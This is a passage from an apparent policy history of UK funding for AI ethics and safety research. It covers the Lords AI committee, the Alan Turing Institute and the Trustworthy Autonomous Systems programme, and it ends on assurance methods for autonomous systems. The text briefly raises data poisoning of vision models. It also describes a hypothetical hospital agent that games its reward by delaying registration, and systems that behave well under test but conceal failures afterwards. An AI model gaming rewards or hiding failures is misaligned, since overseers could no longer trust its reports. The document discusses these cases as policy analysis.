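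The appendix also examined the Alvey Programme, which the government launched in 1983 to strengthen British computing. It had £350 million over four years, including £200 million from the government, but failed in its main aim of making British firms more competitive. Its director, Brian Oakley, later said it had put too much into pure research and too little into developing products. The programme's evaluators thought such research had been necessary but could not make the industry competitive on its own.

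Anyone who accepted these lessons would have been wary of a programme on controlling AGI, which would have paid for basic research on a technology that did not exist. The history is good evidence that AI researchers promise too much, but weaker evidence against preparing in case they are one day right. Slow progress up to 2018 was a reason to doubt the survey forecasts that Owen Cotton-Barratt had given MPs, but a government could put the odds much lower than the surveys did and still think some research worthwhile, especially if it would take many years.

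Researchers who worried about existential risk had some influence on the report. The committee opened with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI, in which the reader gets a convincing fake email asking for bank details. A footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 study by the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several other organisations. The committee used the study to illustrate automated phishing, a much smaller danger than those these centres existed to study.

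### What the Lords proposed

The committee wanted funders to require applicants for AI grants to show that they understood the implications of their research and how others might misuse it. That would have made many researchers think briefly about harm, at little cost, but it would not have paid anyone to study the subject full time.

The Lords came closer to asking for safety research in a recommendation on cybersecurity, which called for further research into protecting datasets from sabotage. An attacker might, for instance, add mislabelled pictures to the examples a car's vision system learns from, so that it misreads a road sign. Work on defences would count towards the broad total. The Lords also asked the government to encourage new ways of auditing datasets, so that AI would not repeat past prejudices.

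The committee suggested five ethical principles for AI in general. The last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. Like the principles of robotics agreed at EPSRC's 2010 retreat, it restricts what people may do with a machine. A developer could follow it in good faith and still unintentionally train a system that learned to deceive.

The committee also proposed a global summit on norms for designing and regulating AI. The government held an AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, by which time its attention had moved to the most advanced systems.

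### The government's answer

Sam Gyimah and Margot James, the ministers for science and for digital industries, welcomed the Lords report as "well-informed" in their covering letter (Gyimah and James, 2018). The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) answered the committee's recommendations in order, so it largely covered the same "mundane" risks that the Lords had chosen.

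The government began with the economy and a new national mission to use AI against chronic disease. On public attitudes, it promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI" and to build trust through the new institutions.

Ministers and peers disagreed most clearly about AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. This might delay the use of deep neural networks, whose workings even their designers struggle to interpret. Ministers agreed that transparency was important but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter development, and that achieving it might be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. They wanted to weigh transparency against the benefits of using AI.

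Neither side disputed that some of the most capable systems were hard to understand. The Lords would have accepted slower adoption in sensitive uses until the problem was solved, while ministers were more willing to tolerate systems they could not fully explain. Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside these systems, would have helped both sides. Cotton-Barratt had asked MPs for better tools of this kind in 2016.

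Ministers pointed to data protection law as a safeguard. Where the law requires a fully automated decision, an organisation must tell the person affected, who has 21 days to ask it to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement. This works for a refused benefit or loan, where somebody notices the outcome and can complain, but it would do little about an AI system that was misleading the organisation running it.

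### How far the review's remit explains the gap

The review's limited scope is defensible. Ministers asked how to grow an industry, and Hall and Pesenti answered that question and said openly what they had left out. Neither had been appointed as an expert on ethics or catastrophic risk, and an improvised chapter on controlling advanced AI might well have been poor. The Lords committee was also examining the wider implications, as the minister pointed out in the November 2018 debate.

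This defence applies more to the review than to the government, which was free to add to the recommendations. After accepting them, ministers wrote in the Sector Deal that "we will go further". Their additions included a centre for the safe and ethical use of data, stronger cybersecurity, retraining, and research on how automation would affect different sectors. They could also have added a modest programme on verifying or controlling learning systems. The Commons committee had called for methods to verify such systems 18 months earlier.

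The remit also does not explain why the Lords, who were asked about risk, set superintelligence aside. Their stated reason was that general AI had hardly advanced. If ministers shared that view, it would explain why there was no programme on AGI, but not why there was none on verifying the learning systems that companies were already building. Nick Jennings had told MPs that such verification needed basic research, and the Sector Deal was meant to spread these systems through the economy.

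## Ethics and safety work at the Alan Turing Institute, 2015 to 2026

The Sector Deal did not directly fund AI safety research, so the Alan Turing Institute was the publicly funded body most likely to host it. The institute began in 2015 as the national centre for data science, headquartered at the British Library in London. It added AI to its remit in 2017, on Hall and Pesenti's recommendation, and published the government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in 2019.

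### A joint venture with a small core grant

The Council for Science and Technology proposed a national data science centre in 2013, and George Osborne promised £42 million for one in 2014. EPSRC and five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) set up the Alan Turing Institute as a joint venture, and each gave it a five-year grant. By March 2023 the institute had links with 38 universities and a community of well over 500 researchers, according to its five-year strategy, *Turing 2.0*.

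By then, EPSRC's core grant was £15 million a year. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), it paid for rent, computers, executives and other running costs, and for some of the research. The institute had to find the rest of its funding elsewhere. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, gave £10 million for work on engineering, and UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund provided £38.8 million for the AI for Science and Government programme. A new subject therefore needed either a sponsor or a share of a small flexible budget, and the large sponsors were mostly interested in applications such as air traffic control, medicine and national security.

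Neither the strategy nor the review gives a budget or headcount for ethics or safety. Even better accounts might not have shown how much the institute spent on them. UKRI's auditors found that staff filled in timesheets inconsistently, so the auditors could not rely on the costs recorded for people who split their time between projects. The review panel also found it hard to tell how the institute had used its core grant.

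### Technical research on safe and ethical AI

Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the institute's programme director for AI, led its technical work on safe and ethical AI. The main subjects were robustness, privacy, fairness and interpretability.

Some of the institute's best-known results in this area were on fairness. A company's model can discriminate by race even if the company leaves race out of it. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, three of whom had posts at the institute, imagined an insurer that charges more for red cars. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges careful drivers of that race, even though it never asks about race.

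They tested a model for fairness by asking what it would have predicted if the same person had belonged to a different group. The researcher writes down a causal model of how group membership affects other facts, such as the colour of someone's car. They then change the person's group, update the facts that depend on it, keep the person's underlying traits fixed, and compare the predictions. A model is fair in this sense if the prediction has the same probability distribution in both cases. The test is difficult to rely on because the researcher has to assume the causal model, which data alone can rarely prove right.

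Fairness can also conflict with privacy, because a company can't easily check for racial bias unless it knows its customers' race. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Niki Kilbertus, Weller and colleagues proposed avoiding this conflict with secure multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. A regulator could use it to check a model for bias while the customers' details stayed encrypted.

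Robustness research deals with models that fail when an input changes slightly, such as a vision system that misreads a picture after a few pixels are altered. Robustness and interpretability research are both useful for alignment, but a robust model can still pursue the wrong aim. Fairness tests only work if people can say what they want and check whether they have got it, and overseers may be unable to check this when a system is more capable than they are. This research belongs in the broad total for AI risk funding, but its cost is unknown. Little of it seems to have had the purpose that the narrow total requires, though some of the interpretability work might qualify.

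### David Leslie's guide of 2019

The institute set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help government use data science and AI. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide to how a public body should design and run an AI system, made the programme well known. David Leslie, who led the programme's work on ethics, wrote it in collaboration with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. A chapter of the UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* summarises it. Public money funded all of the programme's research.

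Leslie gave safety four objectives: accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Suppose a council uses a model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. Accuracy is how often the model is right. The model is reliable if it consistently behaves as its designers intended, and secure if outsiders can't alter it, shut it down or read the claims. It is robust if it keeps working in difficult conditions, such as when a clerk enters data wrongly or a fraudster learns which answers avoid suspicion.

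Before anyone builds the system, the council's team has to consider whom it might affect and whether the project is ethically acceptable. The team repeats this assessment before launch and again once the system is in use. At every stage it also checks its work against the four safety objectives and records the results in a running log. Leslie called this "process-based governance". It specifies who is responsible for each step and when they must review it, so that an auditor can later find out who decided what.

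Leslie also dealt briefly with misspecified goals, as a problem of robustness. Most of the guide concerns models that learn from a fixed set of examples. But he warned that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might earn it in a way that harms people and that its designers had not foreseen. The hospital agent that shortens recorded waiting times by delaying registration would be an example. He suggested extensive simulation before release, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and a built-in way for people to override the system or shut it down.

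These are sensible precautions for a council in 2019, but they are weaker against a system that understands its situation, because it might behave well in the simulation and badly afterwards. Even the off switch needs research of the kind that DeepMind and Oxford academics had begun by 2016. Leslie attributed the danger to AI systems' lack of common sense and awareness of context, so he was describing less capable systems than those alignment researchers worry about most.

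His definition of reliability also treats doing what the designers intended and following the specification as much the same thing. In the hospital, the agent follows its specification exactly but doesn't do what its designers intended.

Still, the guide, which government bodies had helped to produce, described a central alignment problem four years before ministers set up the taskforce. The problem was therefore on record in the official system, and a lack of documentation doesn't explain why Britain funded no programme on it. But Leslie was telling public bodies how to manage the systems they had, and such advice doesn't lead to a research budget by itself.

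The institute says a dozen government departments put the guide into practice. The National AI Strategy of 2021 made updating it a "key action", according to *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), one of the eight workbooks that resulted. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) introduces the series, which was meant to train public servants to use the process.

### Explaining decisions made with AI

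Leslie also co-authored *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which the institute wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office. The guidance implemented the only recommendation in the Hall-Pesenti review that came close to addressing AI risk.

The guidance describes six kinds of explanation an organisation might owe someone affected by a decision. They cover the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data was used, how the organisation made the decision fair, how it made the system safe and accurate, and what effects the decision may have. The safety explanation uses the same four objectives as Leslie's guide. A patient might care most about safety and a rejected job applicant about fairness, so the organisation has to choose which explanations to put first.

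Umang Bhatt, Weller and colleagues interviewed people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that the main users of explainability methods were engineers looking for faults in their own models, not the people the models affected. That is arguably the more useful practice for safety, since engineers, unlike the people affected, can fix a faulty model.

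### The March 2023 strategy

*Turing 2.0* came out four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It proposed that the institute focus on three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. The institute chose them by asking whether a problem was important, whether AI could transform it, and whether Britain was well placed to lead.

The strategy mentions safety often, usually alongside ethics, as in "safe, ethical and inclusive data science and AI". In his foreword, Adrian Smith, the chief executive, named overpromising, misleading claims, bias, lack of transparency and misuse as risks. Three of the strategy's 17 objectives were for leading the debate on AI standards, ethics and regulation, and none was for keeping advanced AI under control. The existential threat mentioned in the strategy is to life on earth, from climate change and the loss of species.

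In its strategy, the Alan Turing Institute devoted a paragraph to language models, noting that they could write both poetry and computer code. It also described foundation models as infrastructure for the grand challenges and as an example of nationally significant research that it meant to expand, but the strategy has no budget or timetable for this. The institute admitted that its choice of priorities was probably imperfect and promised to watch for new ones, such as quantum computing, financial services and manufacturing.

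One project, the institute's AI for Cyber Defence centre, dealt with capable autonomous systems. It was to study whether software agents trained by reinforcement learning could defend a computer network, and whether they could find weaknesses in ordinary applications. The second question resembles the tests of dangerous capabilities that governments later ran on advanced models, but the centre's stated aim was to improve the means of attacking and defending networks.

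### The criticism over language models

Critics soon said the institute had missed the most important development in its field. In 2023 Martin Goodson, a data scientist and former chair of the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section, argued that it had failed to develop modern AI in Britain. In June that year the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote in a report on AI policy that the Turing had not kept the country at the forefront of the technology.

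In *Turing 2.0*, published before these attacks, the institute said it should "absolutely participate" in foundational science and would build its own capability to support the grand challenges. But it argued that such science could be done in many places at once, and that the research councils were better placed to decide where to fund it.

Limited funding reasonably explains why the institute had not built a British ChatGPT. Its core grant of £15 million, much of it for overheads, could not have paid for a competitor to OpenAI. For a couple of years before the review, EPSRC had also awarded the grant one year at a time, which made any long programme risky. Funding is a weaker excuse for not foreseeing the rise of language models, because studying other people's models costs far less than training them, and OpenAI had published GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020.

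The criticism is also relevant to safety, because a national institute with a strong group working on large models would have had people able to test them when ministers became worried in 2023. But the critics were mainly concerned with Britain's place in the technology, and an institute that had followed their advice might have spent the money on making models more capable.

### EPSRC's review

EPSRC's independent panel worked from May to December 2023, and EPSRC published the panel's report in March 2024. Nick Jennings, who chaired the panel, had told MPs in 2016 that verifying systems that adapt was an unsolved problem needing basic research. The panel did not ask whether the institute was working on that problem, and its terms of reference did not require it to.

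The panel praised the quality of the research, including work on verifying fairness in AI models, but thought the institute was badly set up for a national role. Every trustee had a veto, which slowed decisions. The founding universities still had the most influence although they no longer provided core funding, and some other universities regarded the institute as a competitor for grants. The panel made further core funding conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan.

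The panel praised the institute's ethics work, calling the guidance for policymakers "a significant achievement". The institute listed ethics and standards among its five most significant activities, but not the technical research on robustness. However, the panel thought the ethics work was poorly connected to the rest of the institute's work, and suggested that the institute routinely build its ethical findings into its research programmes. It could not see how the teams doing this work would fit into the new strategy, and warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation.

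Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as chief executive, welcomed the report and said the institute was already acting on the conditions and had rewritten its constitutional documents as EPSRC and the panel required. The panel had recommended at least £15 million a year. UKRI agreed to £100 million over five years, a third more than that minimum, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*.

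### The turn to defence

The institute promised in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) to concentrate on fewer projects with the potential for greater impact. The Guardian reported that year that about 50 people, a tenth of the staff, were at risk of redundancy, and that projects on online safety, housing and health inequality were closing.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's board proposing that the institute shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Patrick Vallance, another minister, confirmed this in a written answer that September (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Also in July, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from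 ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025).

Some staff objected. One told Packer, in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that a single focus was "too narrow" for a technology with so many uses. The technology department replied that the institute relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input". Under the weaker version of the Haldane principle, a minister can probably press an institute to change its whole mission. Kyle's letter shows how directly ministers could steer a nominally independent charity when they wanted to. The published record shows no similar letter from a minister to the institute about the control of advanced AI before 2023.

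Innes stepped down in 2025. That October the institute announced a new programme that still covered the environment and health as well as defence (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). In April 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. George Williamson took over as chief executive in May, with a plan due by September. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress".

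The ethics work continued through the first part of this upheaval. In November 2024 the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a method that the institute's researchers had developed for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights. In March 2026 the institute's home page still featured its research on children's rights in AI. But when the institute advertised for a senior scientist that October, its stated mission areas, which did not include ethics or public policy, were environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI.

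In the job advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, the Alan Turing Institute sought someone to lead a team that would build and train its own language models. The institute argued that relying on foreign models limits Britain's ability to examine the most advanced systems closely enough for "robust AI safety". It expected the team's work to support interpretability research and independent evaluation.

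## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2019 to 2024

While the Turing Institute was advising public bodies on AI ethics, EPSRC was setting up the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme to study how driverless cars, drones, care robots and decision-making software could deserve people's trust. By early 2021 the programme involved more than 130 researchers at over 20 universities. In a presentation that March, Middleton (2021), a computer scientist at Southampton, called it the world's largest research programme in trustworthy AI and autonomous systems.

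### From a Big Idea to a programme

EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative let researchers propose subjects they thought deserved major investment. Researchers proposed autonomous systems, and EPSRC submitted the idea to the second wave of the Strategic Priorities Fund, where it competed with bids from the other research councils.

UKRI wanted the fund to support programmes that crossed disciplines, served the priorities of government departments and responded to new opportunities. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) lists the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme against all three aims. EPSRC's partners in government were the Ministry of Defence, the transport and digital policy departments, and the national security side of the Cabinet Office. All had reason to care about vehicles, drones and connected devices that were close to everyday use. The fund's summary calls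 the programme a step to "de-risk this emerging technology".

In the same wave, the fund put £20 million into research on space weather, the solar storms that can disrupt satellites and power grids. The fund was evidently open to supporting preparation for rare and severe events, so a programme on controlling advanced AI would have fitted alongside this one if somebody had bid for it.

UKRI moved quickly once it had the money. On 18 October 2019 it held a "Town Hall" meeting to help researchers find partners from other disciplines, since it expected bids to be multidisciplinary (UKRI, *Equality Impact Assessment*, 2021). Outline bids to run the programme's central hub were due less than eight weeks later, on 12 December, according to a notice circulated by ARPAS-UK, the drone industry's trade association. Groups bidding for the research themes had until 20 February 2020.

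### Where the £33 million went

The hub received £11.7 million and was to spend £4 million of it on small "pump-priming" projects, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022). UKRI planned to spend about £3 million on each of seven research groups, which it called nodes. Together, these sums come to about £32.7 million, while published totals for the programme range from £33 million to £34 million. Rounding and running costs may explain the differences.

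Middleton gave the budget for small projects as up to £5 million, not £4 million. Both figures are probably right, because UKRI normally pays universities 80% of a project's full cost, including overheads, and 80% of £5 million is £4 million. The hub expected to fund 25 to 80 of these projects, each worth £50,000 to £150,000, and any British research organisation could apply.

Southampton led the hub in partnership with Nottingham and King's College London, and the computer scientist Sarvapali Ramchurn was its director. Wendy Hall, who had co-led the 2017 review of the AI industry, ran the hub's training programme, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Over 60 organisations joined as partners at the start, including BAE Systems, Boeing, the BBC, Shell and Microsoft Research.

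Accounts of the programme disagree about whether it had six nodes or seven. ResearchConnect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* lists seven themes in the original call: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. When UKRI announced the winners in 2020, it named only six, with none for responsibility, and did not explain the omission.

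In February 2021, UKRI (2021) opened a competition on responsibility alone. It offered up to £3 million from the same fund, the cost of one node, for up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000. Applicants had to explain how they would meet "the unmet needs of the existing TAS programme". The money for the seventh node almost certainly went into this competition, so the programme had seven themes but six nodes. King's College London still described seven nodes in 2022, apparently based on the original plan.

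### The case for trust

In its October 2019 announcement, UKRI spoke of "tearing down barriers that can prevent society from trusting and using" autonomous systems, as reported in Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to 'address key challenges'*. UKRI gave the example of a robot that helps elderly people.

UKRI explained its reasoning more fully in the call on responsibility. Autonomous systems already worked in controlled conditions, but they were far more likely to behave unexpectedly in places full of people, where many more things could vary. Such behaviour could do serious harm, turn the public against the systems and "compromise widespread deployment". UKRI treated the harm as a reason for research in itself, but the end result it promised was that industry and society would adopt the technology more effectively.

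The hub's founders wrote on Horizon's page about the hub that public opinion on complex science "can have dramatic effects on industrial sectors", and gave GM crops, fracking and global warming as examples. AAAI and UKCRC had also used GM crops as an example in their evidence to MPs in 2016. GM crops and fracking suit a comparison with an industry that fears public rejection, which fracking companies had good reason to fear. Global warming is an odd addition, because climate scientists have mostly struggled to persuade people to take a danger seriously rather than to accept a product.

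The comparison also covers only one way that trust can go wrong, which is that people reject a safe machine. They can also rely on an unsafe one. That mistake matters more for loss of control, since users would keep trusting a system that concealed its failures for as long as the concealment worked. The hub's leaders allowed for this in principle. Their slogan was that systems should be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", and someone studying deceptive AI could have applied for funding under the first half.

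The leaders thought research on near-term technologies was needed immediately. Derek McAuley, who led the Nottingham team, said in the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop trustworthy autonomous systems* that research was "urgently needed" on technologies from robot care workers to automated credit scoring, because society would benefit from them only if people adopted them. Ramchurn's examples in June 2020 were a self-driving car on the school run and an app that traces virus infections.

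### What the seven themes produced

| Theme | Leader | University |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster, with Cranfield |
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Responsibility | several smaller grants | Edinburgh (Shannon Vallor) and others |

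The trust node at Heriot-Watt University studied how to manage trust between people and systems that make their own decisions. Other parts of the programme also studied this. For one of the hub's projects, researchers held a workshop with experts from industry and universities. McGarry (2021) wrote up the workshop in *Trust Me?* and concluded that trust is a "distributed concern", meaning that it depends on a web of relationships and not on the machine alone.

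The security node reached a compatible result by a different method, a study of what people said about automated systems. People who trusted regulators and manufacturers more also tended to trust the systems more, according to the node's final report, TAS-S (2024). This correlation can't establish that better regulators would make people more trusting. But if it holds up, public confidence is a poor guide to whether a machine is safe, because people are partly judging the institutions around it.

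At York, Calinescu's resilience team wanted systems that could cope with unforeseen situations while respecting social, legal and ethical norms. The team had 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers at five universities, according to the University of York (2020). Calinescu and colleagues later presented DAISY, a robot-assisted system for deciding which patients in an emergency department need attention first. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for an event where the researchers displayed their work, lists DAISY's aim as relieving overcrowded departments and overloaded staff, but includes no results from patients.

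The programme's security researchers developed a method for inferring an unknown drone's intentions from its movement. It combined machine learning with the physics of how drones are steered, so the model did not have to learn the laws of motion from examples. They reported a 48.28% improvement over traditional methods in distinguishing between kinds of intention. This figure is relative, so it can't be used to work out how often the method would be wrong.

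The method infers the goal a human operator has given a drone by sorting the drone's behaviour into one of several known classes. Alignment research can also involve inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour, but a developer who suspects that a model has learned an unwanted goal has no list of known classes to choose from.

The same node tried to measure how much electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep a skidding car on course, had reduced crashes. Estimates ranged from 38% to 77% depending on the method, and crashes had already been falling before carmakers introduced the technology. Evidence for a new driverless car will be even harder to interpret, because stability control is simpler and more widely used.

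Bristol's Functionality node studied systems that change what they do after release. It came closest to addressing the problem of verifying systems that adapt, which Nick Jennings had raised with MPs in 2016. One of its projects, AERoS, dealt with robot swarms, where the group's behaviour emerges from many small interactions rather than being programmed directly. The TAS Functionality Node's *All publications* lists AERoS among papers accepted for a 2023 conference on computer safety.

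In its farewell message, the TAS Functionality Node also listed new approaches to the formal verification of swarms, design guidelines for soft robots whose properties change, and ideas for regulating systems that learn during operation. These methods apply to particular kinds of machine. The node's main finding was that letting a system change its function complicates every stage from specification to regulation, which suggests that a general method was not yet close.

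Leicester's verifiability node worked on checking that autonomous systems meet their specifications. An exhibit called Verified Autonomy at the 2024 showcase offered "a unifying framework" for verifying complex systems quickly and easily, although the showcase programme does not describe any system verified with it. Lancaster's security researchers worked on the mathematics of the same problem, using linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to search for barrier certificates. These are functions that prove a system starting in a safe state can never reach an unsafe one. Such a proof covers only the mathematical model of the machine and the unsafe states that someone has specified.

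Edinburgh received £3.2 million for governance and regulation (University of Edinburgh, *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation*). Ramamoorthy's team argued that rules for responsibility and accountability must develop alongside the systems they govern, and set out to build tools for both developers and regulators. The node's partners included NASA's Ames research centre, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the insurer Legal & General (Design Informatics, *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*). Members of the node also worked with the hub and other colleagues to write a joint response to the government's 2023 proposals for regulating AI (TAS Hub, 2023).

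One of the responsibility grants went to the philosopher Shannon Vallor for Making Systems Answer, a project that began in January 2022 (the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant*). It addressed "responsibility gaps", which arise when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. For example, a doctor may have followed a model's advice in good faith, while the developer met the specification and the hospital bought the product properly. Vallor proposed to bridge these gaps through what she called dialogical design. Her work could help an injured patient get an answer, which is valuable even if nobody can prevent the next failure.

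### Outputs and evaluation

The security node published the most detailed accounts of its results. By October 2024 its team of 34 had produced 62 publications, which had been cited 219 times, an average of about 3.5 citations each. The most-cited had 21, though many of the publications were too recent to have been cited much. The node also contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, and gave rise to Mindgard, an AI security company that raised venture capital.

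Other researchers in the programme advised on policy. Ramchurn gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in a session that covered accountability. In 2021 the hub held a conference with RUSI, a defence think tank, where speakers presented work on assuring machine learning (RUSI and UKRI TAS Hub).

There is less independent evidence of the programme's impact. The programme's own team produced a brochure on its impact in February 2024, which EPSRC recommends as an account of what the £33.7 million achieved. The consultants who evaluated the Strategic Priorities Fund did not include the programme among their eight case studies. Rosemberg and Brown noted that only five of the fund's 34 programmes had completed a final impact evaluation by the end of April 2025.

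The evaluators found that papers from across the fund had a field-adjusted citation score of 1.65, compared with 1.34 for British papers in general. Policy documents also cited the fund's papers more often than papers from other UKRI grants. These averages mix robotics with air pollution, plant diseases and modern slavery, so they are almost no use for judging any one programme.

The evaluators judged the fund against its three aims. The autonomous systems programme probably did well at bringing disciplines together, with lawyers, sociologists and psychologists working alongside engineers. But a programme could meet all three aims without making any machine safer. A better test would be whether a regulator approved or rejected a system because of the programme's methods, or whether an operator used them to find a fault it would otherwise have missed.

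### Language models and loss of control

UKRI suggested accountability, privacy, fairness, public attitudes, and moral and legal responsibility as topics for the 2021 responsibility competition. In describing what it wanted, it did not mention language models, loss of control, or reward misspecification, where the reward used to train a system fails to capture what its designers want. It came closest to the control problem in referring to "unexpected and/or undesirable results" and the need for "meaningful and appropriate oversight". The seven themes in the 2019 call don't name any of those three subjects either.

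The researchers' own lists are similar. The 2021 conference with RUSI included a language processing project, SafeSpacesNLP. Trust, blame and ethics are recurring subjects in the papers from the programme's symposium listed in researchr's *TAS 2023* (2023). The March 2024 showcase, held 15 months after ChatGPT's release, had 26 exhibits, including a translating robot, a smart wheelchair and a jazz quartet with three AI players. None of the exhibit descriptions mentions language models or reward misspecification.

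Two exhibits concerned control of autonomous systems, in healthcare and in transport. They were meant to ensure that the people accountable for a system know enough about it and have enough control over it. Organisations have long had this problem, for example when a manager answers for equipment that only a contractor understands. The descriptions don't suggest that either exhibit dealt with systems more capable than their overseers.

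Titles and short descriptions are a rough test, so one of the hub's small projects could have studied these subjects under another name. But a major strand of work on them would probably have appeared at an event celebrating the programme's achievements.

The security node's researchers began using language models towards the end of their work. They had come to think that people's concerns about trust and safety were hard to reduce to numbers in a pre-programmed routine, so they tried using a language model to bring ethical reasoning into simple transport decisions. They also built an online demonstration of navigation that takes account of social values. Like alignment research, this work aimed to make a machine act on human values. But it relied on the language model to supply those values, so the method works only if the model applies them reliably.

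It is partly unfair to criticise UKRI for focusing on robots just before language models became dominant, because it had fixed the programme's themes by December 2019 and OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. The programme also covered software. UKRI defined autonomous systems as anything from software algorithms to robots that can make independent decisions, which would have included a language model that acts on its own. The hub's planned applications included insurance, lending and trading.

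The timing is a weaker excuse for the money that UKRI and the hub awarded later. Up to £7 million for small projects and responsibility grants was still unallocated when GPT-3 appeared. The hub planned to invite applications for small projects twice a year and to base later themes partly on "grand challenges" suggested by researchers anywhere in the world. This gave it a way to change direction that most research programmes lack.

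McAuley and Ramchurn were justified in spending most of the £33 million as they did. The problem was urgent because driverless cars could already kill people, hospitals were trying out AI, and regulators needed help with both. Some of what their colleagues learned about accountability should also carry over to language models. But the urgency doesn't explain why so little of the flexible money seems to have gone to the systems that were changing fastest.

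Hall raised a related worry in February 2023, telling MPs that Britain needed to build "sovereign capabilities" in AI. MPs heard that the country risked falling behind unless the government invested in university research, according to Research Professional News' *“Auditing” approach for real-time regulation of AI could ensure ethical development*. This was a call for more money rather than a criticism of how the programme had spent its share. UKRI later awarded £30.7 million to Responsible AI UK, another consortium led by Southampton.

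## How the safety of an autonomous system is assured, and where alignment differs

Much of the safety research British funders paid for in these years was on assurance. Its methods are easiest to explain with a single machine, such as a delivery robot that carries shopping along pavements and must not hit pedestrians. The robot has cameras, a laser scanner, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to detect people, and ordinary software that decides when to drive, wait or brake.

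### Conditions, hazards and requirements

The engineers begin by setting limits on where and when the robot may operate. They might choose the pavements of one town, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at walking pace. Their later safety claims apply only within these limits, so tighter limits make the claims easier to support but the robot less useful.

Next, engineers list the hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A robot moving towards someone it hasn't detected is a hazard, and so is one that parks across a dropped kerb and forces a wheelchair user into the road. Engineers remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others, for instance by capping the robot's speed. British safety regulation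 requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator can stop reducing it when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The engineers then write requirements. "The robot must not strike pedestrians" cannot be used directly to test a neural network that only draws boxes around objects in pictures, so someone has to translate it into requirements for the network itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for machine-learning components, which covers this step. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university paid for the work.

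The main example is a car that must identify any pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The car's neural network must therefore draw a box around each person that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. It must also detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. Expert review or simulation must then show that a network meeting these narrow requirements would make the car safe at the crossing.

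### Proving properties of the decision-making code

EPSRC partly funded work by Michael Fisher's group at the University of Liverpool on the software that makes an autonomous system's decisions. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) separated this software from the part that controls the motors so that they could check it on its own. They wrote it as a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, such as "path clear", and a plan is a rule for what to do given the current beliefs and goals.

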